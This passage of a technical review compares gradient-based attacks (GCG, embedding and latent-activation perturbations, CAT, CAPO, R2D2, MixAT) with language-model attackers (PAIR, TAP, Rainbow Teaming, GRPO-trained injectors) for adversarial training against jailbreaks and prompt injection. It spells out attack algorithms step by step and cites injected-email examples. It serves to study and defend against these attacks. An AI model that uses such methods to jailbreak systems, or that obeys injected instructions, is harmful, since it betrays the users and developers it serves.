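# White-box gradient attacks and black-box language-model attackers in robustness training

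## Prompt injection, adversarial training and what an attacker can see

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model, such as an assistant that reads a user's mail or an agent that browses the web. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow an instruction neither its developer nor its user authorised. The injection is indirect when that text is in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, so the attacker never has to converse with the model. Developers harden models through adversarial training, in which they attack a model, train it to behave well under those attacks, and usually create new attacks as the model changes. Two kinds of adversary can supply these attacks. One is an algorithm with access to the model's internals, which computes attacks from gradients, the derivatives that measure how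 a small change to the input would change the output. The other is a second language model, which writes attacks as ordinary text and sees only the target's responses. Outsiders who attack a released model mostly have to write text too, so a developer who trains against gradient attacks is relying on the robustness to extend to a different kind of attack.

### Injected instructions and jailbreaks

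Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, and they argued that the line between the two blurs once an application fetches outside documents. They also observed that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model.

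A model can follow instructions embedded in its data even when nobody is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) simulated an email client using Phi-3-medium, a small open model, which was told to summarise the user's mail and never act on requests in it. One message, signed Daniel, announced a team-building event and asked the recipient to reply with the subject line "Confirm". The user wanted a summary, but the model sent the reply. Daniel's request was harmless and meant for a human reader, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a summary of unread mail and one of the emails directs the agent to forward tax documents to a stranger.

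*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem so that the application labels each part of the input as trusted or untrusted, and the attacker cannot forge the labels. The model therefore has the information it needs to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and the remaining problem is getting it to respect the labels.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are different attacks, although the literature often treats them together. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get content that the model was trained to refuse, so refusal is a complete defence. In an indirect injection, the user has a legitimate task, and the malicious sentence is embedded in material the model needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference precise with two yes-or-no checks on every agent run, one for whether the agent carried out the attacker's task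 and one for whether it finished the user's. An agent that halts at the first suspicious line avoids the attacker's task but leaves the user's unfinished. Chen and colleagues state a stricter ideal, that the model should give the same distribution of outputs on an injected input as the undefended model gives on the clean input.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) points out that a model can lower an attacker's success rate just by doing less. The project rewarded defending models only when they both resisted the attack and completed the original task. Good results on jailbreaks also need some care when applied to prompt injection, because an agent has to complete its task as well as refuse harmful instructions.

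### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input drawn from the data 𝒟, y for the correct answer, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set 𝒮. In the inner loop, the attacker searches for the δ in 𝒮 that maximizes the loss on each example. The trainer then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked example, and the two steps alternate. For prompt injection, x is the user's request together with the data the model reads, δ is the text the attacker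 inserts, and y is a response that does what the user asked.

In the image experiments, 𝒮 contained every alteration that shifts no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The search used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back into 𝒮 if it falls outside. If training drives the loss close to zero for every δ in 𝒮, no attack in 𝒮 can work, no matter who looks for it or what they can see. This guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside 𝒮, and it depends on the search having found the worst cases, which nobody can fully verify for a large network.

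The method worked within those limits. The best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest gradient attackers in the tests and more than 95% against attackers without access to the network. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46% and 64% respectively. Attackers with less access did worse, as expected when all attackers search the same set of small pixel changes.

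With text, the developer has no obvious choice for either the set 𝒮 in the formula or the method of searching it. Two sentences can give the same instruction without sharing a word, so text has no counterpart to "a small change to each pixel". The set might consist of short strings of arbitrary tokens (the word fragments a model reads), numerical shifts to the model's internal representations that match no text, or any paragraph a person could write. Gradient methods for searching the set include Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps the tokens of a suffix, and attacks that perturb the vectors representing the input or the activations deeper in the network. A language model can search the set instead, either as a search-based attacker, which rewrites its attempts using feedback, or as an RL attacker, which is trained for the task with reinforcement learning.

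The choice of searcher matters even when 𝒮 is large, because the model trains only on the attacks the searcher finds. For this reason, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind research agenda *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, doubt that adversarial training necessarily produces a robust model. It may only fix the model's weakness to one kind of adversary that is easy to find. Chen and colleagues note that full adversarial training attacks the latest version of the model at every step, and that effective tokens are much harder to find than effective pixels. Developers therefore have a constant incentive to train on whichever attacks take the least compute to find.

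### Degrees of access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, perhaps only the ability to send queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use slightly different definitions and count an attacker who sees token probabilities as black-box. For language-model agents, a finer scale is more useful than either scheme.

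| Access | What the attacker gets | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | Every internal value, and the effect on it of any change to the input | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Token probabilities (grey-box) | How likely each possible next token was | The developer; customers, where the service returns them |
| Full transcripts | The agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results | The developer; outsiders in part |
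| Final outputs | The reply or the visible action | Any user |
| No queries | Nothing before the attack, and perhaps nothing after it | A stranger who plants text on a web page |

A developer who is training a model has the most access on this scale. He et al. describe this setting as a sandbox in which the defender holds the weights, sets both the user's task and the attacker's, knows exactly which string is the injection, and can check with a program which task the agent completed. The defender loses all of these advantages on release. The deployed model is not told whether a document contains an injection, or where, and the defender does not know what method the attacker used.

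An outside attacker can place text in the data an agent will read, but cannot alter the user's request, the developer's standing instructions or the weights. Researchers tend to give the attacker generous knowledge and access beyond this. Chen and colleagues let the attacker know the user's request and the surrounding data, and He and colleagues allow repeated queries with a view of each resulting transcript. A real attacker may have less access. For example, OpenAI shows its agent's reasoning traces to its own automated attacker but withholds them from outside users, and calls this an "asymmetric advantage".

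Chen et al. leave gradient attacks out of their main threat model, partly because attackers can't access a deployed model's weights and partly because the attacks produce unreadable strings, which a filter for improbable text can catch. The first reason doesn't apply to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one has white-box access to it. He et al. add that gradient attacks are hard to use against agents, which alternate between writing text and calling tools, because gradients don't pass through a tool call.

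Outsiders can seldom mount white-box attacks, but developers may still have reason to train against them. NIST gives the usual reason for white-box analysis, which is that it tests a system against the worst case. A model that withstands an attacker who sees everything should also withstand one who sees little. This inference is sound for images, because both attackers choose from the same set 𝒮. It is less reliable for text, because an outsider sees less than the developer but can write anything, at any length, including kinds of text that a gradient search never produces.

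### Measuring attacks and defences

Most of the measurements use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack works. One common source of cases is AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It places agents in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts and plants injections in the data their tools return. Fixed program code then checks whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's, or both. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

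An attack success rate (ASR) means little without two other measures, because a low ASR can come from incompetence. Benign utility is how well the model does its ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task properly. In their first tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models that fall for an injection often fail at the attacker's task too.

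Attackers can also try more than once. Under ASR@k, a case counts as broken if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.9% for 800, the number Chen and colleagues use in their AgentDojo tests. A defence that stops nearly all single attempts may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can send a few hundred emails.

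The calculation holds for individual cases but not for averages across them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, for jailbreaks, each harmful prompt followed the formula, but the average success rate typically rose more slowly with k because some prompts were far harder than others. For example, if 100 cases each have a 1% chance of breaking on a single attempt, ASR@100 is 63%. If one case always breaks and the other 99 never do, the average single-attempt rate is still 1%, but ASR@100 is only 1%.

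Attempts may also not be independent. Researchers often store n attempts on a case, count the s successes, and compute the chance that a random k of them include at least one success, which is 1 − C(n−s, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this describes a real attacker only if the attempts are genuinely different. In one of its test conditions, a hundred attempts sent the same prompt to a model with its randomness switched off, so they differed only through noise in how the server batched requests.

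The strength of the attack matters at least as much as the number of tries. Static attacks reuse the same prewritten strings on every target, while adaptive attacks are optimised against a particular one. He et al. point out that "adaptive" can mean that the attacker knows the defence or that the attacker refines the attack by querying the model, and a strong test includes both. Nasr et al. tested Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. It held AgentDojo's static attacks to an ASR as low as 1%, but their adaptive search raised the ASR above 95%. A static score is therefore best read as a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

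SEP, a test set by Zverev and colleagues, measures how well a model separates instructions from data. Each of its 9,160 cases places a harmless request in the data, such as asking what a group of crows is called, and checks whether the answer appears in the output, which should deal only with the user's task. The test requires only the model's outputs and involves no attacker, so its results don't depend on anyone's skill at breaking that separation.

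### The question of carry-over

Carry-over is robustness learned against one kind of attack that also holds against another. A fair test would start from one model and train two copies on the same tasks with the same computing budget, one against attacks computed from gradients and the other against attacks written by a language model. It would then attack both copies, and a baseline copy with no adversarial training, using readable injections that were not in either copy's training and refining them separately against each copy over many attempts. Robustness has carried over if the gradient-trained copy's ASR@k is well below the baseline's and close to that of the copy trained against language-model attacks, with benign utility intact. It has not carried over if the gradient-trained copy resists the perturbations it was trained on but readable injections succeed against it about as often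 as against the baseline.

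## Training attacks computed from the model's own gradients

Developers can train a model against several kinds of gradient attack, which differ in how far they depart from text. A language model converts each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a few dozen layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Someone with the weights can intervene at any of these stages. Searching for an attack takes much less computation over the vectors or the activations in later layers than over the tokens, but an outsider who can only send text could not use the resulting attacks.

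Researchers built these methods mainly to defend against jailbreaks, so a training example usually contains a harmful request, the refusal the developer wants, and the compliant reply the attacker wants. The same algorithms can train a model to resist prompt injection if the attacker's preferred reply is one that carries out the injected instruction.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG as an attack that leaves the user's request intact and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments. The algorithm looks for the suffix that makes a chosen target string as likely as possible. If x₁:ₙ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and x* is a target of H tokens, the loss is

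$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

The target is an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but that would have singled out one of many replies equally useful to the attacker and tied the suffix to a single request. An opening is enough because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The target includes the restatement because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke could also make the model begin with "Sure".

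Minimising this loss is difficult because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Llama 2, one of the models in the tests, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token changes and roughly 10⁹⁰ possible values overall. GCG uses the gradient to decide which changes are worth trying:

1. It writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors gives an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token went there.
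2. At each position it keeps the k tokens with the most negative gradient, which are the ones that should lower the loss most. With k = 256 and 20 positions, this leaves 5,120 candidate swaps.
3. It draws a random batch of 512 of these candidates and runs the model on each resulting prompt to compute the true loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix, for 500 rounds in the standard setting.

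The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing a token is a large change, so the estimates are often wrong. This step also accounts for nearly all of the computation. A full run takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes through the model, and because each round starts from the result of the previous one, the rounds can't run in parallel even with extra hardware.

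Small choices in the search can greatly change an attack's success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm, ranks swaps by gradient as GCG does, but it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations per round, AutoPrompt made the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, against 88% for GCG. On Llama 2 the figures were 3% and 57%. A developer who had trained and tested with AutoPrompt would have thought Llama 2 far more robust than it was.

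Computing a GCG suffix requires the model's weights, but the result is a string that anyone can paste into a chat window. Zou and colleagues added up the loss over 25 harmful requests and several open models, which gave suffixes that each work on many requests. When they tried these suffixes on commercial models of the time, at least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Success on models outside the optimisation rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models kept decreasing. This suggests that the later token swaps exploited quirks of the open models.

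### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

Adversarial training needs fresh attacks at every update, and GCG is too slow to supply them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Attacking just eight prompts from scratch at each of 500 updates would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts throughout training, each with its own target string, instead of starting each attack from scratch. At each iteration, it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model on the results. An attack that stays in the pool therefore accumulates token swaps made against successive versions of the model. Because the suffixes in the pool could become too similar, R2D2 resets a random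 20% of the pool every 50 updates.

The model's own loss has three parts. Writing t for the harmful target, x for the attacked prompt and p_θ for the model's probabilities, the first two are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t\mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

The away loss lowers the probability of the target that GCG has just made more likely, and the toward loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal sentence. The third part trains the model as usual on harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, to keep it useful for harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way in 16 hours on eight A100s. The resulting model was very hard to break with GCG, but its robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG.

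R2D2 reduces the compute needed for the inner loop by running only five GCG steps per update, one per cent of a full run. Each update therefore trains the model on partly optimised suffixes, and the method relies on further optimisation of the suffixes in the pool to strengthen them over time. The attacks also all have the same form, an imperative request followed by a short run of mostly unreadable tokens.

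### Continuous embedding attacks

The main obstacle for GCG disappears if the attacker doesn't need a text string. The network represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, which usually contains several thousand numbers. Only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary correspond to text, but the network can process other vectors too, so gradient descent can adjust the input in arbitrarily small steps.

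Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, kept GCG's objective, an affirmative opening, and optimised the embeddings directly. If e stands for the embeddings of the prompt, e_adv for the perturbation, y for the target and F for the model, each step is

$$e_{\text{adv}}^{\,t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{\,t} - \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(F(e + e_{\text{adv}}^{\,t}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

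The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction in each coordinate, so every number in every embedding moves up or down by the same amount, α. All the tokens change at once, whereas GCG changes one per round. On Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the attack triggered the target response for every request in Zou and colleagues' set of harmful behaviours, after 8.8 forward and backward passes on average. Without the sign function, it still worked but took about ten times as many iterations.

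The perturbation had no size limit, and the embeddings it produced matched no words. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) later kept the instruction's own embeddings fixed and added free vectors after them, because altering the instruction risked degrading the text the model then wrote. On most of the models attacked, a single free vector was enough to get compliance with every harmful request at some point in the optimisation, whereas twenty GCG tokens often fail. The attack is stronger because its vectors don't have to correspond to text, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that this also makes it useless against a service that accepts only typed input and prevents it from transferring between models, since each has its own embedding space. It is therefore a threat to open-weight models, while the developer of a closed model can use it as an inner loop of adversarial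 training that takes little compute.

### CAT and CAPO

An unconstrained attack is poorly suited to training because no model withstands it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that an unconstrained embedding attack on their own hardened models drove the attacker's loss to zero in every case. During training, they kept each token's perturbation within a radius ε of the original embedding. The main text gives ε as 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, while the appendix lists 30% for the two smallest models. The allowed set 𝒮 in the min-max formula of adversarial training is therefore a small ball around the embedding of each token in a harmful request.

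Their first algorithm, CAT, works as follows. For a harmful prompt x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ, the inner loop takes ten signed-gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, while keeping the perturbation δ inside the ball. The trainer then updates the weights to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

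The first expectation is the robustness loss, which has the same toward and away parts as R2D2. The second is the utility loss, which trains the model to answer ordinary requests from a dataset 𝒟ᵤ well and involves no attack. In practice, utility examples outnumber harmful ones by seven to one.

CAT's attacker minimises the loss on one particular wrong answer, whereas in the original min-max scheme, Mądry and colleagues' attacker maximised the same loss on the correct answer that the defender minimised. Xhonneux and colleagues discuss the alternative, an attack that makes the refusal less likely, and leave it to future work. A targeted attack is closer to what a jailbreaker wants, but it trains the model only against perturbations that lead to the harmful replies in the dataset.

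The away part can dominate training because the logarithm of a harmful reply's probability has no lower limit. In early experiments, models trained too far on this part stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore sets cut-offs for both the toward and away parts, beyond which further progress has almost no effect on training.

The second algorithm, CAPO, builds the restraint into the loss itself and needs no utility data. It adapts IPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With θ₀ for the weights before training, CAPO brings the following quantity close to zero:

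$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

The two logarithms compare the model under attack with the original model on the clean prompt. Their difference measures how much more strongly the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful reply than the original did. The loss is lowest when this difference is 1/(2β) and rises again beyond that. The published settings use a β of 0.25, so the target difference is 2, which corresponds to odds of refusal over compliance about 7.4 times those of the original model. The original model is given only the clean prompt because training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues attacked it too in a closely related loss.

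They also ran the preference training without any attack, to test whether the extra fine-tuning alone explained the results. GCG's success rates barely changed, so the gains came from the perturbations. Ten steps may be more than necessary. On Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, a single step equal in length to the radius gave a similar gain against GCG but reduced utility somewhat more. A wider radius generally increased robustness and lowered utility. How well these gains held against readable attacks varied a good deal between models.

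### Perturbing activations inside the network

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea at a deeper layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network in two. The first part, f, turns the input into activations at a chosen layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. The attack goes in between:

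$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Casper and colleagues wanted robustness to failures that the developer hasn't thought of, including trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data. They were not thinking of an attacker who can access the activations. They hypothesized that deeper layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form, so a small change to the activations there might set off a failure that is hard to find by searching through inputs. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) similarly argues that the method can expose a weakness without an example input that triggers it.

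Many activation patterns cannot result from any input. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a model that resists a larger set of perturbations may also resist attacks the developer did not foresee. But it also means that the model trains on some states that will never occur. To limit this waste, they clipped each perturbed activation to the range of values in the unperturbed batch.

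They chose the layer by trial and error, settling on a fairly early one, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Within a layer, they got the best results by perturbing the residual stream, the running total of activations to which every layer adds its output. Their attack is untargeted, meaning it makes the correct output less likely without steering towards any particular wrong one. As a control, they trained other copies of each model with random perturbations of the same size.

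Latent training usually gave a better trade-off between clean performance and robustness than perturbing the inputs. The advantage was large on images and small on text classification, and results on text generation were mixed. Both kinds of training removed planted trojans in some configurations and entrenched them in others. The experiments did not include jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, with no principled way to set the perturbation limit ε.

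Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. For each harmful prompt they collected a harmless completion c and a harmful one r. Writing P for the probability that the perturbed model assigns to a completion, the attacker and the defender minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r)-\log\big(1-P(c)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}}=-\log P(c)-\log\big(1-P(r)\big)$$

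The two losses are the same except that the completions are swapped, so this attacker directly makes the refusal less likely, unlike CAT's, as well as making the harmful answer more likely. An additional loss term, computed without any attack, helps keep the model useful on harmless requests. This term was ordinary training on harmless conversations for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it penalized any change in the model's predictions on such conversations, which generally preserved performance better.

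The perturbation applies only at the prompt's token positions, not the completion's, because the attacker and defender train on different completions. Sheshadri and colleagues also got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one. In the jailbreak experiments they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit on the perturbation's L2 norm, or length. These runs also included CAT-style embedding attacks, so their results reflect the combination of both attacks.

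In a comparison on Llama 3, one model was trained with untargeted perturbations, which aimed only to prevent a refusal. It did about as well against some attacks as the model trained with targeted perturbations, but much worse against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Both of those attacks are meant to make the model start a harmful answer, which the targeted model had been trained to resist. Untargeted training did less damage to general performance.

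### MixAT

In CAT the perturbations surround the harmful request as the dataset happens to word it. A paraphrase can be far from that wording in embedding space, and a small ball around the original may not come near it. *MIXAT* (2025) addresses this by moving the centre of the ball. A language model first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies from an earlier jailbreak method, PAP, and the CAT attack then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. If 𝓡(x) is the set of rewritings of x, the training set of attacks is

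$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

By default, half of the batches use rewritten prompts and half use the plain request, since a model that saw too few plain requests became worse at refusing them. The method combines the two kinds of adversary, because a language model writes the starting points and a gradient search perturbs them.

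A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on rewritten prompts in some batches and perturbed original prompts in others, without combining the two. It was generally less robust than MixAT, so the combination itself improves robustness. Generating all the attacks in advance, against the model before adversarial training, also reduced robustness. On Llama 3, the share of harmful requests that at least one test attack could break rose from 25% to 52.5%.

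MixAT was weakest against GCG, which its training doesn't include. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with GCG suffixes, using only 100 steps for each, largely closed the gap. But it increased the training time for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H200 GPU from about 2 hours to 16.

### Comparing the costs

Xhonneux and colleagues measured computation in passes through the network. R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to update a suffix over five steps, while a CAT or CAPO attack takes 10 of each. Over a whole training run, they count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. They report that continuous training needs 299 times fewer passes, which is the ratio for CAPO. The same totals give a ratio of about 708 for CAT.

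These ratios probably overstate the practical difference. The R2D2 total assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts in each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates that refresh eight, which appears to be a sixteenth of the attack work. The number of passes is also an imperfect measure of time. Nearly all of GCG's passes are forward passes, which take less compute than backward ones, and a GPU can evaluate many candidate swaps together, while the steps of an embedding attack must run in sequence. In *MIXAT*'s comparison of training costs for models of this size, R2D2 took 128 A100-hours and cost about $192, while CAT took about 13 A100-hours and cost $20. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran R2D2 themselves and found that their latent training used over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

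Cost also depends on the length of training. MixAT cost about $11 on the same A100s, less than CAT, because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer. Even so, every method that works on embeddings or activations is at least several times cheaper than R2D2, and cheap enough for a developer to attack every harmful example anew at every update.

The table compares the attacks. Computing any of them requires the model's weights and gradients, and the access column lists what an attacker needs to use the result.

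| Attack | What it perturbs | Can someone type the result? | Access needed to use it | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens of a suffix | Yes, though it is mostly unreadable | Text input | 20 minutes on an A100 for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| R2D2's inner loop | Tokens of a suffix kept in a pool | Yes | Text input | 2,570 passes per five-step refresh |
| Unlimited embedding attack | Token embeddings, by any amount | No | Direct input of embeddings | 8.8 forward and backward passes on average, on Llama 2 |
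| CAT and CAPO | Token embeddings, within a radius | No | Direct input of embeddings | 20 passes |
| Untargeted latent attack | Activations at one layer | No | Control of activations | No figure per attack |
| Targeted latent attack | Activations at several layers, each with its own limit | No | Control of activations | No figure per attack; training with embedding attacks included takes 9 times the passes of plain refusal training |
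| MixAT | Embeddings of a rewritten prompt, within a radius | Only the rewritten prompt | Direct input of embeddings | No figure per attack; about $11 for a training run, of which the rewriting is under $1 |

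## Training attacks written by another language model

A language model can attack another model without gradients by writing a prompt, reading the reply and trying again. GCG has to assemble a suffix one token at a time, but a language model can already write whole sentences that make sense in context. A search-based attacker's weights stay fixed, while RL training adjusts the attacker's weights to make successful kinds of attack more likely. The search methods come mostly from jailbreak research, and researchers later adapted them to prompt injection.

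### Rewriting in a loop

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack that uses three models. An attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If not, the prompt, answer and verdict go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker assesses what to improve before writing the next version. The target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation, so it has no record of the failed attempts.

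PAIR runs 30 conversations in parallel and stops each after three prompts, so it sends at most 90 queries per harmful request. It succeeded on 88% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, averaging 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% and used about 256,000 queries per success.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote most often, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it miscounted only 7% of the failed attacks, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. With such a judge, PAIR will sometimes keep rewriting a prompt that has already worked.

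Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, expanded PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in the search.
2. An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for what the attacker wants, before the target receives them.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
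4. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. With only one variation per prompt, success fell to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran this version up to 40 times per request to make up for its smaller number of queries. Without the relevance check in the second step, success was 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. Without the check, off-topic prompts can displace useful ones among the ten that are kept.

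TAP and PAIR both did poorly on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Mehrotra and colleagues report success rates of 4% for TAP, 0% for PAIR and 54% for GCG, which would mean that gradients found many attacks that rewriting missed. But Chao and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, report only 2% for GCG on the same model and 4% for PAIR. These tests therefore don't establish which kind of attacker is stronger against a model that resists most attacks.

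### Keeping an archive of varied attacks

TAP selects prompts by score alone, so the ten it keeps can all be versions of the same idea. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computation, avoids this by keeping the best solution of each kind in a separate cell of a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied it to attack prompts, with axes such as the category of harm and the style of attack. The system picks a stored prompt and a cell to fill, and a mutator model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The target responds, a judge model assesses the response, and the new prompt replaces any prompt already in the cell if it is better. The original MAP-Elites, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out in pseudocode, instead changes a solution first and then works out which cell the result belongs in.

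Filling one cell by modifying an attack from another is efficient because the changes needed are often small. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the example of a prompt about criminal planning that also works for cybercrime when slightly modified.

Nasr and colleagues used a genetic search of this type for prompt injection. At each step, their mutator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new injections. They found scoring the hardest part to design. A plain record of success or failure does not show whether the search is making progress, and they did not find token probabilities useful either. They therefore gave the mutator the target's output and a numerical score from a critic model. Their archive sorts injections by length and diversity. These properties are more superficial than the attack styles in *Rainbow Teaming*,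 so two cells could hold long and short versions of the same strategy.

### Training the attacker with GRPO

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every case, but an RL attacker can apply what it learned on earlier cases to new ones. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, compared how many queries to the target each method needed on 1,700 prompt injection cases. TAP needed about 48 per case and PIAR about 44. Their RL attacker, PISmith, used 15,000 queries in training and then ten per case, for a total of 32,000 compared with TAP's 82,110. At these rates, PISmith uses fewer total queries than TAP after about 390 cases, which a developer producing training data would soon pass. Yin and colleagues also suggest training the target alongside the attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

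PISmith and the two other systems described below, RL-Hammer and AutoInject, all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that is also common in training models for mathematical reasoning. The attacker is the policy, meaning the model whose behaviour the training changes. One round works as follows:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent forward a file, and samples a group of K different injections for it.
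2. The system puts each injection into a separate copy of the data the target will read, such as the result of a tool call, and runs the target.
3. A program or a judge model assigns a reward r of 1 if the target carried out the goal and 0 if it did not.
4. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that injection did than the rest of its group.
5. The update makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

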